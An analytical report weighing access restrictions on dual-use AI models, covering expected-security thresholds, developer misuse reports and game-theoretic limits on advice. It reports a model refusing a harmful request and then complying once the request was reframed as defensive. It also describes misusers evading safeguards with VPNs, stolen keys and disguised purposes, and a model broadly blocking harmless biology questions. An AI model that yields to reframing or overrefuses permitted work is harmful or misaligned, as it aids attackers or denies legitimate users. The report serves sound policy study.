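# Can developers justify restricting dual-use AI models when they cannot tell legitimate users from misusers?

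## What is the developer deciding, and what does it not know?

A dual-use AI model has abilities that can be used for protective or beneficial work and also for serious harm. Developers offer such models over the internet to many people their staff never meet, and they must decide who may use which abilities. An access restriction is any rule by which a developer withholds a model, or some of its abilities, from some or all users.

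In computer security, for example, a capable model can read a large program's code and find vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that let an outsider break in. An engineer might run that search to learn what to repair in her employer's software, and an intruder might run it on the same software to find a way in. Until one of them acts on the results, they have done the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which can be the first step towards a patch or an attack.

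Laboratories that print DNA to order faced the dual-use problem before AI developers did. A customer could use the DNA for research or, in theory, for a biological weapon, so the laboratory has to screen its orders (Shevlane, 2022, *Structured Access*). The developer of a model that can help with virology is in much the same position. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) lists virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics as fields in which a developer might want to switch a model's knowledge on for some users and off for others.

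A legitimate user is a person or organisation that would use the restricted ability for lawful, beneficial or defensive work, and a misuser is one that would use it to cause serious harm. Both terms describe what somebody would do with access, which neither an application form nor the wording of a request can show directly. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it declined. When they wrote instead as someone who feared such treatment and wanted to recognise it, the model listed tactics with sample phrases. Anybody who wants to make a coworker unhappy can ask the second question. Mattsson and colleagues say an AI has "no situational awareness" when it cannot tell whether its advice goes to a defender, an attacker or both.

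### The range of restrictions

If a developer has no way to treat users differently, it can only release the model to everyone or to no one. In practice there are several positions in between. From strictest to loosest:

1. The developer withholds the model. Defenders may still get something out of it: *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders an advantage in access to AI, describes an owner that lets almost nobody touch the model but uses it to run test attacks on other organisations' systems and tells them what it found.
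2. The developer gives access to named partners. It picks them itself, for instance a small group of security firms whose work protects many other organisations.
3. The developer sets up verified tiers. Users apply and prove who they are, and stronger proof opens more of the model. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber works this way, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).
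4. The developer lets everyone in but trains the model to refuse certain requests. Here the rule looks at what the user asks for and not at who is asking. In an example that OpenAI published, a user asks GPT-5.5 to try an exploit (a working attack on a particular flaw) against a live target, and the model offers to help check systems that the user owns.
5. The developer monitors use and removes offenders. Automated classifiers score conversations for signs of harm, and the developer blocks accounts that break its rules. A misuser keeps access until something gives them away.
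6. The developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then download the model and run it on their own machines.

Most developers combine these. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI announced refusals, automated monitoring and an identity check for the same model. The order of the list is also only approximate, because one model can be at different points on it for different people. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) proposes that companies fill in a grid, with groups of users as rows (governments, trusted auditors, researchers, the public) and kinds of access as columns (a chat window, a programming interface, the ability to retrain the model, the weights themselves), and judge each cell separately. Giving the public a chat window is a very different decision from letting the public download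 the weights, even though the model is the same.

Open weights differ from everything above them in the list because the developer cannot take them back. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) note in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that people can share a published model worldwide, keep it indefinitely and use it without anyone monitoring them. They can also retrain it so that it no longer refuses anything. A developer that is uncertain therefore has a reason to start with strict access, which it can loosen later, but only if it can keep hold of the weights. Stability AI tried to do so in 2022 by first offering its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

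Starting strict also harms legitimate users. *Asymmetry by Design* criticizes developers for tending to decide based on what a misuser could do with an ability, without asking whether important defenders could safely adopt it. Meanwhile, attackers may get similar abilities from openly available models slightly behind the best ones, by theft, or by building their own. If defenders go without during that time, they fall behind, which the report calls an "offensive overhang". It recommends that even the strictest regime allow access for selected defenders.

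### From GPT-2 to structured access

The modern form of the question dates from February 2019, when OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version of GPT-2, its model that wrote coherent paragraphs. It feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. The company called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

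A staged release followed, in which a developer publishes a family of models one after another and studies the effects in between. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that the version with 124 million parameters came out in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion nine months after the first. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) Four research organisations could study the larger versions before the public could use them.

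When OpenAI released the last version of GPT-2, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. MIT Technology Review reported that some praised the company for starting a discussion about norms, while other researchers argued that successful copies of GPT-2 had made withholding the model pointless. The lack of strong evidence of misuse over the nine months of releases doesn't settle who was right, because the model could have been harmless, or dangerous but released slowly enough for people to adjust.

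Shevlane's 2022 chapter, which gave the field much of its present vocabulary, defines structured access as a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system. The developer designs this interaction to prevent the user from doing harm with the system or bypassing its limits by altering or copying it. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the system, either through software (the model refuses) or procedure (the developer vets applicants). Modification and reproduction controls protect the use controls, mostly by keeping the weights on the developer's own servers. Shevlane compares the arrangement to a keycard that opens only some rooms of a building.

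He does not count GPT-2 as a case of it. OpenAI had chosen which files to publish, which he calls selective disclosure, and the smaller models were worse at everything, including harmless tasks. His general objection is that know-how has no "sweet spot", because a user who has enough of it to work the technology at all can also do harm. Microsoft researchers ran into this with a chatbot called DialoGPT. Worried about offensive output, they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could get nothing from the model unless they found a substitute for that code online, which gave them full use of it.

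Shevlane also addresses the objection that his scheme gives a great deal of power to AI companies, which have a commercial interest in the outcome. He answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, but for the most part the companies still decide for themselves.

The question became practical in April 2026, when Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too capable for general release and put it to defensive use under a programme called Project Glasswing. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI later released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting software flaws, only to vetted security customers.

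### Three kinds of ignorance

A developer that says it "does not know its users" may be missing any of three facts, and people often run them together.

The developer may not know the base rate of misuse, which is the share of misusers among those who would use the model if access were open. Nobody can observe this rate directly before release, and developers' observations tend to miss the most dangerous people. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible misusers of GPT-2 into three levels: people with little skill, who may just be curious; people with moderate programming skills, who could build something like a spam tool; and advanced persistent threats, the security term for skilled and well-funded groups such as those that states sponsor. OpenAI monitored public forums and found some people discussing misuse but no sign that they could carry it out. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that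 this method catches the lower two levels and that state-level groups are hard to monitor at all.

The developer may not know which users are misusers, even if it knows the exact base rate. If it knew that exactly 10 of 10,000 applicants were misusers, it would still have to work out which 10. Checks on identity and employment narrow the field, though how far they do so is a large question in itself. OpenAI asks applicants to Daybreak, its programme for vetted security users, for identification and details of professional use, but says on the application page that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

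The developer may not know how much harm each misuser could do. That depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the next best tool. Developers estimate uplift with dangerous capability evaluations, which are sets of test tasks that stand in for the steps of a real attack. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, describes using such tests to decide whether a model needs safeguards. But the tests measure the model, and much of the harm depends on the person's skill, money, patience and other available resources. Kembery and Reed expect modelling different malicious actors over time to be a significant challenge, and they advise companies not to make definitive statements on thin evidence.

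People can easily mistake evidence about one of these questions for an answer to another. Even if misusers are rare, open access may be unsafe, because one of them may be able to do enormous damage. A model may also score highly on a hacking test even if everyone who would use it for hacking already has an equally good tool. The evidence on all three questions was poor in 2024, when a survey by Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson found that work on access relied largely on theoretical risks and benefits. But waiting for better data is also risky. Shah and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a developer has to prepare for severe harms before there is clear evidence of the abilities that would cause them.

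### One applicant at three stages

Whether a restriction is good can depend on when one judges it. Economists' terms for this come largely from *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983), which compares definitions of an efficient rule when people hold private information. The definitions differ partly in the stage at which each person's welfare is measured: ex ante, interim or ex post. A hypothetical applicant can pass through all three stages.

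Suppose that in January a developer is writing the access rule for a model that finds flaws in hospital software. Nobody has applied yet, and the developer believes that 1 in 100 applicants will be a misuser. This is the ex ante stage, when the developer has only probabilities and doesn't know any applicant's type (legitimate user or misuser) or any outcome. The rule is judged by its effects across all applicants, and the consultant who will apply in March is for now just one of them. Strictly, the ex ante view requires that even she not know her own type. No real applicant meets that condition, but assuming it lets us judge a rule without favouring those who already know how they will fare under it.

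When she applies in March, she knows that she has a contract with a hospital and means to report whatever she finds. The developer doesn't know this. It has only the 1 in 100 figure and whatever her form adds. This is the interim stage, at which each user knows their own type but the developer does not. She can say that she is honest, but a criminal would say the same. If the rule excludes her, she is worse off and knows it, however sound the rule looked in January.

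The developer turned her down, she searched with weaker tools, and by December a gang had got into the hospital's network through a flaw she missed. December is the ex post stage, when everybody knows the users' types and the outcomes. Judged from this stage, the refusal was plainly a loss. If the form had come from the one misuser in the hundred, a refusal under the same rule might have stopped an attack.

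The verdict on a rule can depend on the stage at which it is judged. Holmstrom and Myerson construct a case in which a rule counts as efficient, given what people have an incentive to reveal, yet everyone it applies to might vote to reject it. *Robust Efficiency*, a later paper in the same line of work, reports that Holmstrom and Myerson treated the ex post stage as the point at which all information has become public. Developers seldom reach that point, because they learn little about what the people they refused would have done with access.

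Lawyers and regulators also use "ex post" for measures taken after misuse has happened, such as suing for damages, prosecuting, or closing an account. A legislature can still judge such a measure ex ante, for example by estimating, before any attack, how many attacks the threat of a lawsuit will deter. From here on, this report uses "ex post" only for the standpoint from which one judges, and calls lawsuits, prosecutions and closed accounts "measures after misuse".

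## When does refusing everyone raise expected security?

In January, the developer of the hospital model knew roughly what share of its future applicants would be misusers, but nothing else about them. If it cannot learn more, it has to treat them all alike. Refusing everyone then makes people safer only if misusers would have caused more losses than legitimate users would have prevented.

Call the base rate of misuse m, so that a share m of applicants are misusers and a share 1 − m are legitimate. Let B be the losses that an average legitimate user would prevent with access, and H the losses that an average misuser would cause. Both are uplift, so they leave out whatever the person could have done with the next best tool. If the developer gives access to an applicant picked at random, the expected losses prevented are (1 − m)B and the expected losses caused are mH. If it refuses, both are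 zero. Open access therefore does better when

(1 − m)B > mH

Adding mB to both sides gives B > m(B + H), and dividing by B + H gives the base rate at which open access breaks even:

m* = B / (B + H)

A developer that cares only about expected security should open access if m is below m* and refuse everyone if m is above it. The number of applicants makes no difference, because it multiplies the expected benefit and the expected harm equally. When H is much larger than B, m* is close to B/H. For example, if a misuser does a thousand times as much harm as a legitimate user prevents, the developer can tolerate about one misuser per thousand applicants.

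### A million applicants

Suppose 1,000,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are misusers. Each legitimate user would prevent $100 of losses, and each misuser would cause $1 million of losses. With open access, the 999,900 legitimate users would prevent $99.99 million of losses and the 100 misusers would cause $100 million, so refusing everyone would reduce net losses by $10,000. The threshold m*, above which refusing everyone is better, is 99.99 misusers per million applicants, and the actual rate is 100 per million.

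If the misusers could have done half of this harm with other tools, H falls to $500,000, misuse costs $50 million, and release is better by $49.99 million. But legitimate users also have other tools, so the developer has to make the same correction for them. If they could have prevented half of their losses without the model, B falls to $50 and refusing everyone is better again.

| What changes | Losses prevented | Losses caused | Better choice |
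|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $99.99 million | $100 million | Refuse, by $10,000 |
| 99 misusers instead of 100 | $99.99 million | $99 million | Release, by $0.99 million |
| Half the harm would happen anyway | $99.99 million | $50 million | Release, by $49.99 million |
| Half the benefit would happen anyway | $49.995 million | $100 million | Refuse, by $50.005 million |
| Half of both would happen anyway | $49.995 million | $50 million | Refuse, by $5,000 |

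Misusers do have other tools, including "uncensored" language models, which people have altered or trained not to refuse harmful requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examines 11,598 of these models and finds that sellers and users in underground communities want them mainly for erotic role-play, malicious code and help with hacking. How close they come to restricted models has to be measured, and it varies by ability. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, a guide to refusal policy from an AI security company, suggests a rough rule. Techniques at about undergraduate level are easy to find elsewhere, so refusing to explain them prevents little harm, while expert knowledge is harder to find. A developer should therefore run the test separately for each ability it might restrict, since H could be near zero for one and very large for another.

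### Anderljung and Hazell's conditions

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, use almost the same quantities. They ask when society should restrict what AI models can do and who can use them, instead of limiting the damage from misuse or punishing it afterwards. Restrictions nearly always hinder some good uses too, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they propose two ratios for judging it.

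Their Value Ratio is the ratio of misuses to legitimate uses, multiplied by the ratio of the average harm of a misuse to the average benefit of a legitimate use. If everyone uses the model once, this equals mH / ((1 − m)B). A value above 1 means misuse does more harm than legitimate use does good. In the million-applicant example, it is 1.0001.

Their Targetedness Ratio compares how much a restriction reduces misuse with how much it reduces legitimate use. (Their written definition inverts this ratio, but their equation and the rest of their argument need it this way round.) They multiply the two ratios, and by the arithmetic above, a restriction raises expected security when the product is more than 1. Refusing everyone removes all misuse and all legitimate use, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1, and the product is above 1 exactly when m is above m*. A restriction that falls more heavily on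 misusers can raise expected security even when refusing everyone would not, which is why developers try to screen applicants.

From this they draw three conditions for restricting capabilities.

**Other measures are not effective enough.** This condition concerns H, which should include only the harm that remains after victims have protected themselves and the authorities have responded. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of nuclear weapons, which are difficult to defend against and dangerous to retaliate against, so governments try to limit who can get them. The threat of punishment also affects m, since it deters some people from trying.

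**The harm from misuse is large.** Refusing everyone raises expected security when mH is greater than (1 − m)B. DeepNude, an app that used AI to remove people's clothes in photographs, had so little legitimate use that B was close to zero, so almost any misuse was enough to justify refusing everyone. But Anderljung and Hazell also apply this condition to harms that are large in absolute terms even though the benefits are larger. In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting in MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally avoids toxic molecules. Within hours, using a 2015 MacBook, they had a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some of which the program predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Under the threshold formula, open access is better whenever the benefits are larger, however large the harm is. Anderljung and Hazell conclude that severe harms justify more investment in designing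 a restriction that spares legitimate users, which is not an argument for refusing everyone.

**The restriction can be targeted.** This depends on how much of (1 − m)B the restriction eliminates. Refusing everyone eliminates all of it, so it always fails this condition and has to be justified by the other two.

Anderljung and Hazell join the three conditions with "and" in the abstract of their 2023 paper, but requiring all three would rule out every blanket refusal. Their later summary, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, requires only "some or all" of the conditions to hold. The looser version fits the rest of their argument better, because they also think we should prefer some capabilities not to exist.

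### How a small error reverses the verdict

In the example, a single misuser out of a million applicants changes the answer. No developer can estimate m that precisely. Suppose a developer investigated 10,000 randomly chosen applicants without making a mistake. At the true rate of 100 per million, it would expect to find one misuser, but 37% of the time it would find none. Finding none would be consistent with any rate up to about 300 per million, at 95% confidence. So the developer still couldn't tell which side of the threshold it was on.

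A small error in the estimated number of misusers matters little near the break-even point, because releasing and refusing have almost the same result there. If the developer releases the model when there are 100 misusers, the benefits and harms are each about $100 million, and the net loss is only $10,000. Mistakes become expensive when the estimate is wrong by a large factor. Suppose the developer's best guess is 100 misusers, but it thinks the true number is equally likely to be 50 or 200. Release would gain about $50 million with 50 misusers and lose about $100 million with 200. The average is a loss of about $25 million, so the developer should refuse, even though its best guess is almost exactly at the break-even point.

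This is because expected security depends on the mean of m, and the mean of 50 and 200 is 125. Whenever an estimate could be wrong by the same factor in either direction, the mean is higher than the middle guess. The same is true of H and B, so uncertainty about the benefits can have the opposite effect.

Errors in m and H may also be positively correlated. If a model turns out to be easier to misuse than its developer thought, more people will misuse it and each will probably do more damage. Suppose there are equal chances of 50 misusers who cause $500,000 each and of 150 who cause $1.5 million each. Across the two cases, the average number of misusers is 100 and the average harm per misuser is $1 million, which multiply to $100 million. Expected losses are $125 million, because the larger number of misusers comes with the larger harm. When the errors are correlated in this way, a developer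 that estimates m and H separately and multiplies the averages will underestimate expected losses.

### What developers' misuse reports reveal

Developers publish many figures on the misuse they catch, but these don't give a base rate. On its enforcement statistics page, Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026).

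It would be a mistake to read this as a sixteenfold increase in serious misusers. Anthropic doesn't give the number of users beside the number of bans, so nobody can work out a share from them. It also bans people for breaking its commercial terms or for using its models from countries it doesn't serve, and many of those people may be harmless. And it makes mistakes: in the first half of 2026 it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. At OpenAI too, action against an account can have a purpose unrelated to attacks. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the company acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over attempts to copy its models. (Some copies could later help attackers, because a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards.)

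Case studies are closer to what this report means by misuse, but developers choose which cases to include. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, selected from a larger number because there was enough detail to classify their techniques. OpenAI disrupted and reported on over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but a network can include any number of people. OpenAI sometimes withholds account totals, as it did in October 2026 when it banned groups of accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence operations, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

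Even with a complete count of misusers, a developer would have to divide by the number of people who would use the restricted ability, because dividing by its whole user base would make m look far too small. In OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, the company's threat investigator Jack Stubbs estimates that three people use ChatGPT to protect themselves from scams for every attempt by a scammer to misuse it. If each attempt is counted as one person, misusers are a quarter of those who use ChatGPT for anything to do with scams, but a tiny share of all its users. At a base rate of one in four, open access passes the test only if a scammer does less than three times as much harm as a protected user avoids.

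#### Why detected cases understate misuse

There are several reasons to think that developers miss many misusers, beyond the difficulty of monitoring state-level groups that OpenAI ran into with GPT-2.

- Attackers spread their work across products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different AI models at different points in an operation. Each developer then sees only some of the requests, and these may look innocent on their own.
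- Some never use a commercial model. A person who runs an uncensored model on their own computer doesn't appear in any developer's figures, though the same person might well apply if a much better model became available to everyone.
- Others hide where they are and what they want. The Chinese influence operators in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get around the company's block on access from China.
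- Some operate under a legitimate customer's name. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's key for an AI service during a break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

The number of detected accounts isn't a strict minimum for the number of misusers, because one misuser can open many accounts and a few of the people whom developers classify as misusers are innocent. However, developers correct wrongful bans when people appeal, while they get no such reports from the misusers they fail to detect.

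The reports are more useful on H, because they show how uneven it is. The operators in OpenAI's June 2026 report posted comments and cartoons that drew little or no response, so their H was close to zero. At the other extreme, Guru and colleagues describe a group that used Anthropic's coding tool to break into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, and this group got 100, while the average was 46.8. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used the model to move from one machine to another inside a network, and those accounts had an average score of 56.4. (The score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict losses.)

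Harm per misuser may also be rising. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second, although Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI still thought that attackers were using its models to speed up old methods, not gaining new offensive abilities. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) had reported a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing individuals who kept up attacks on many victims at once, which it said would have required many skilled people a year earlier. These were the most notable cases Anthropic had found, so they don't show how much harm an average misuser does.

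A developer with a threshold near 100 per million would learn from this only that a few misusers probably account for most of the harm, since it already knew that m is above zero.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out benefits other than security. A model that finds flaws in software also helps people write it, and a model that knows virology helps people study for exams. Refusal comes out only $10,000 ahead in the original example, so release would be better if each of the 999,900 legitimate users got just over one cent of other value from the model. A developer can reasonably count this value, but it is then arguing that access makes people better off overall, not that it makes them safer.

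It also treats release as a single decision, although a developer can withdraw a hosted model and can't take back published weights. Suppose the dollar figures are totals for a year, and the developer that thinks 50 and 200 misusers equally likely would learn the true number after one month. If it publishes the weights, it expects to lose $25 million, as before. If it keeps the model on its own servers, it can withdraw the model after a month if there are 200 misusers, losing about $8 million, and keep offering it if there are 50. It then expects to gain about $21 million, so hosting the model passes the test even though publishing the weights to the same users fails it.

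This depends on the developer learning quickly, and the misuse reports give little reason to expect that. It also depends on the harm arriving gradually, because the developer could not withdraw the model in time to prevent a single catastrophe in the first month.

Rare, very large harms are the hardest to account for. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of "a serious risk of a major attack" with casualties that could reach the millions. H in principle includes such an attack, since it averages over everything misusers might do, but an estimate based on past cases will leave it out because it hasn't happened.

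In the version of the example where half the harm would happen anyway, release is better than refusal by $49.99 million. If release could also lead to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, refusal becomes the better choice when release raises the chance of that catastrophe by more than about 1 in 20,000. No experiment can measure a probability that small, and experience isn't much help either. If the true figure were 1 in 10,000 for each release, twice the break-even level, a developer could release 100 such models and still have a 99% chance of seeing no catastrophe.

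### Is precaution a sound reply?

Developers have responded to this kind of uncertainty with precaution. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to Opus 5, which is weaker at biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knowingly accepted turning away many harmless requests because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules of the classifier that selects which requests to pass on, which cut handovers to Opus 5 by about 85% in its own tests. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

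One version of precaution says that a developer should refuse whenever serious harm is possible. This rule doesn't work, because refusing can also lead to serious harm. If the consultant can't search the hospital's software properly, a gang may find the flaw first. The developer is uncertain about both B and H, so a rule against taking any uncertain risk of a serious loss would forbid both refusing and allowing access.

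Precaution is easier to justify as a temporary measure. Refusing everyone at first means losing the benefits of legitimate use during the delay, while opening access immediately might cause irreversible harm. The delay is worthwhile if it is short, the possible harm is irreversible and the developer uses the time to learn something. Fable 5 meets these conditions reasonably well. Anthropic narrowed the restriction within weeks, and people who were refused could still use Opus 5, so they lost only the difference between the two models. Anthropic also argues that the broad block let it launch the model for other work without waiting weeks or months for better safeguards. But the 85% figure measures how many fewer requests the system diverted, so it can't show whether the original block stopped anyone dangerous. The account also comes from the company that made the decision.

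Some people think catastrophes should count for more than their expected harm, perhaps because a society can't recover from them. That is a defensible value judgement, and it is better to make it openly. If a developer counts harm at k times its expected value, the threshold becomes B / (B + kH). In the million-applicant example, k = 2 lowers it from about 100 misusers per million to about 50. Stating k lets others disagree with it and check whether the developer applies the same k to harms caused by refusing.

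A developer that appeals to precaution should at least be able to describe how the catastrophe would happen, give some evidence that its model would help someone cause it, and say what would lead it to loosen the restriction. Otherwise the same argument could be used to restrict any model, including those whose main effect would be to prevent disasters.

### Cyber and biology

The two fields that developers restrict most often differ in both B and H. In cybersecurity, legitimate work improves security directly, since an engineer who finds a flaw may be able to fix it the same day. Irregular therefore warns that refusing such work can significantly weaken defence, and advises developers to weigh wrongful refusals explicitly against wrongful permissions. Cyberattacks can still do great damage. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, a suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters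 broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

In biology the benefits are large but slower to arrive. Researchers may have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A model that helps with such work could save many lives, but a new vaccine must be tested and manufactured before it protects anyone. The worst harm is also much larger than in most cyberattacks, and Anderljung and Hazell think it would be hard to limit the damage from a chemical attack once it had begun. Anthropic also says that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. If so, a developer can't discount H by arguing that the harm would have happened anyway.

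In an invented example, a legitimate user in either field prevents $10,000 of losses. If a misuser in cybersecurity causes $1 million in losses, m* is about 1 in 100. If a misuser in biology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in losses, H is $1 billion and m* is about 1 in 100,000. The biology developer would have to be confident that its users were a thousand times less likely to be misusers than the cybersecurity developer's threshold requires.

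It would struggle to establish this, because misusers in biology are difficult to recognise even after the developer has found them. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five cases of worrying biological research from Anthropic's September report. In one, the company's classifier flagged a request to write a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus, which means research that gives the pathogen new abilities. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* adds that vaccine research can look much like work on a weapon, and that Anthropic chose to be overly cautious. The scientists had evaded its regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work. Even so, Anthropic withheld their names partly because it wasn't sure what they were trying to do, according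 to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

A person who wants to make a biological weapon needs advice, but also materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which other people can withhold. Anderljung and Hazell think such controls, like requiring synthesis companies to screen their orders, probably matter more than restrictions on toxin-predicting models. The better these controls work, the less likely a misuser is to succeed and the lower H is, which weakens the case for refusing everyone. An intruder who wants to exploit a software flaw needs little more than a computer, so the developer of a cyber model can't count on anyone else to stop them later.

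## Can a model help defenders without helping attackers if it cannot tell them apart?

B and H are fixed in the formula for open access. A developer might hope to change them by building a model whose answers help defenders but are useless to attackers. The developer would then have no reason to restrict anyone. Mattsson and colleagues tried this with their question about the unhappy coworker. They warned Claude Opus 5.5 that the person asking might be lying and asked for an answer that would help only a sincere person. The model replied that no answer works only for sincere people but that it could get close, and it suggested steps such as keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague. This advice is hard to misuse, but it may be less useful to a sincere person than the list of tactics the model had given earlier.

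One example can't show whether a cleverer answer would have avoided that loss, so Mattsson and colleagues studied the question as a game between a defender and an attacker, both advised by an AI. The AI gives public advice, meaning advice that reaches both players because the AI cannot tell them apart.

### Zero-sum games and their value

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Mattsson and colleagues don't think most real conflicts are like this, but they chose zero-sum games because help for one side is then exactly harm to the other, which makes it possible to define both precisely and prove things about them.

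Suppose a hospital has one security analyst on duty at night, who can watch either the patient records or the billing system. An intruder attacks one of the two, without knowing which one she is watching. If he picks the one she is watching, he fails. Otherwise the hospital loses these amounts:

| | Intruder attacks records | Intruder attacks billing |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst watches records | $0 | $1 million |
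| Analyst watches billing | $3 million | $0 |

If the analyst always watches the records, an intruder who works this out will attack billing and cost the hospital $1 million. She does better by choosing at random what to watch, with a 3/4 probability of watching the records. An attack on the records then succeeds a quarter of the time and an attack on billing three quarters of the time, and either one costs the hospital $750,000 on average. This is the hospital's maximin strategy, the one that makes its worst expected result as good as possible.

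The intruder's equivalent is his minimax strategy, which makes the hospital's best expected result as bad as possible. He attacks the records with probability 1/4 and billing with probability 3/4. The hospital then loses $750,000 on average, whichever system the analyst watches.

So the hospital can limit its loss to $750,000, and the intruder can make sure that the hospital loses at least that much. This amount is the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees are always equal in a zero-sum game with finitely many options if players can randomise. *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information* (2016) defines the guarantees for fixed choices, where they may differ. With fixed choices, the hospital could only guarantee a loss of at most $1 million, and the intruder couldn't guarantee any loss.

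### The impossibility result

Anyone can solve the hospital's game by hand, but a real network may have thousands of systems to watch and thousands of ways to attack them. In the first of their two models, Mattsson and colleagues assume that the attacker and defender have limited computing power and that the AI does not. The AI can therefore tell them strategies they could not have found themselves. Theorem 2, their main result, is that three conditions can't all hold:

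- Full help for the defender: in every game, the AI gives the defender enough information to compute her maximin strategy.
- Some limit on help for the attacker: in at least one game, the AI does not give the attacker enough information to compute his minimax strategy.
- Public advice: both players get the same advice, and everything they need to understand it.

The limit on help for the attacker is very weak, since a single game is enough to satisfy it, but an AI that always gives the defender full help in public still can't meet it.

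The proof works because an attacker who knows the defender's best strategy has most of what he needs to find his own. Suppose the AI announces, to the intruder as well as the hospital, that the hospital should watch the records with probability 3/4. The intruder first calculates how much damage each attack would do against that plan. Here both attacks would cost the hospital $750,000, so both are worth using. In a large network, many attacks would do less damage, and he could discard them.

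He then needs to decide how often to use each remaining attack. His best mixture has to leave the hospital indifferent between the options in its own plan. Let r be the probability that he attacks the records, b the probability that he attacks billing, and v the hospital's expected loss in millions of dollars. If the analyst watches the records, the expected loss is b, and if she watches billing, it is 3r. This gives him three equations:

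b = v

3r = v

r + b = 1

The solution is r = 1/4, b = 3/4 and v = 3/4, which is the minimax strategy. A large game has more equations, but they are still linear, so a computer can solve them quickly. The difficult part was finding which of the many options matter, and the AI's advice to the hospital has already revealed that.

The equations have a single solution only if the game is "generic", meaning that a strategy mixing k options never leaves the opponent with more than k equally good replies. This condition excludes very few games, because adding a tiny random amount to every payoff makes any game generic with probability one.

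### How much computing power do the players have?

The theorem needs an attacker who can solve linear equations but can't always find his strategy from scratch. Mattsson and colleagues describe this attacker using two classes of problems. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. DET contains the problems, such as solving linear equations with a single solution, that reduce to computing the determinant of a matrix of whole numbers. Many processors working in parallel can solve problems in DET extremely quickly.

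Finding a minimax strategy unaided is as hard as any problem in P, but finding it when given the defender's strategy is in DET. The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve everything the defender can, and everything in DET, but nothing more complex. Most researchers believe that some problems in P are outside DET, though nobody has proved it.

This attacker is slightly odd, because computer scientists usually regard problems in P as manageable, and an ordinary computer can solve quite large zero-sum games. The theorem would matter less if it depended on this particular gap, but Proposition 4 gives a version with a problem thought to be much harder.

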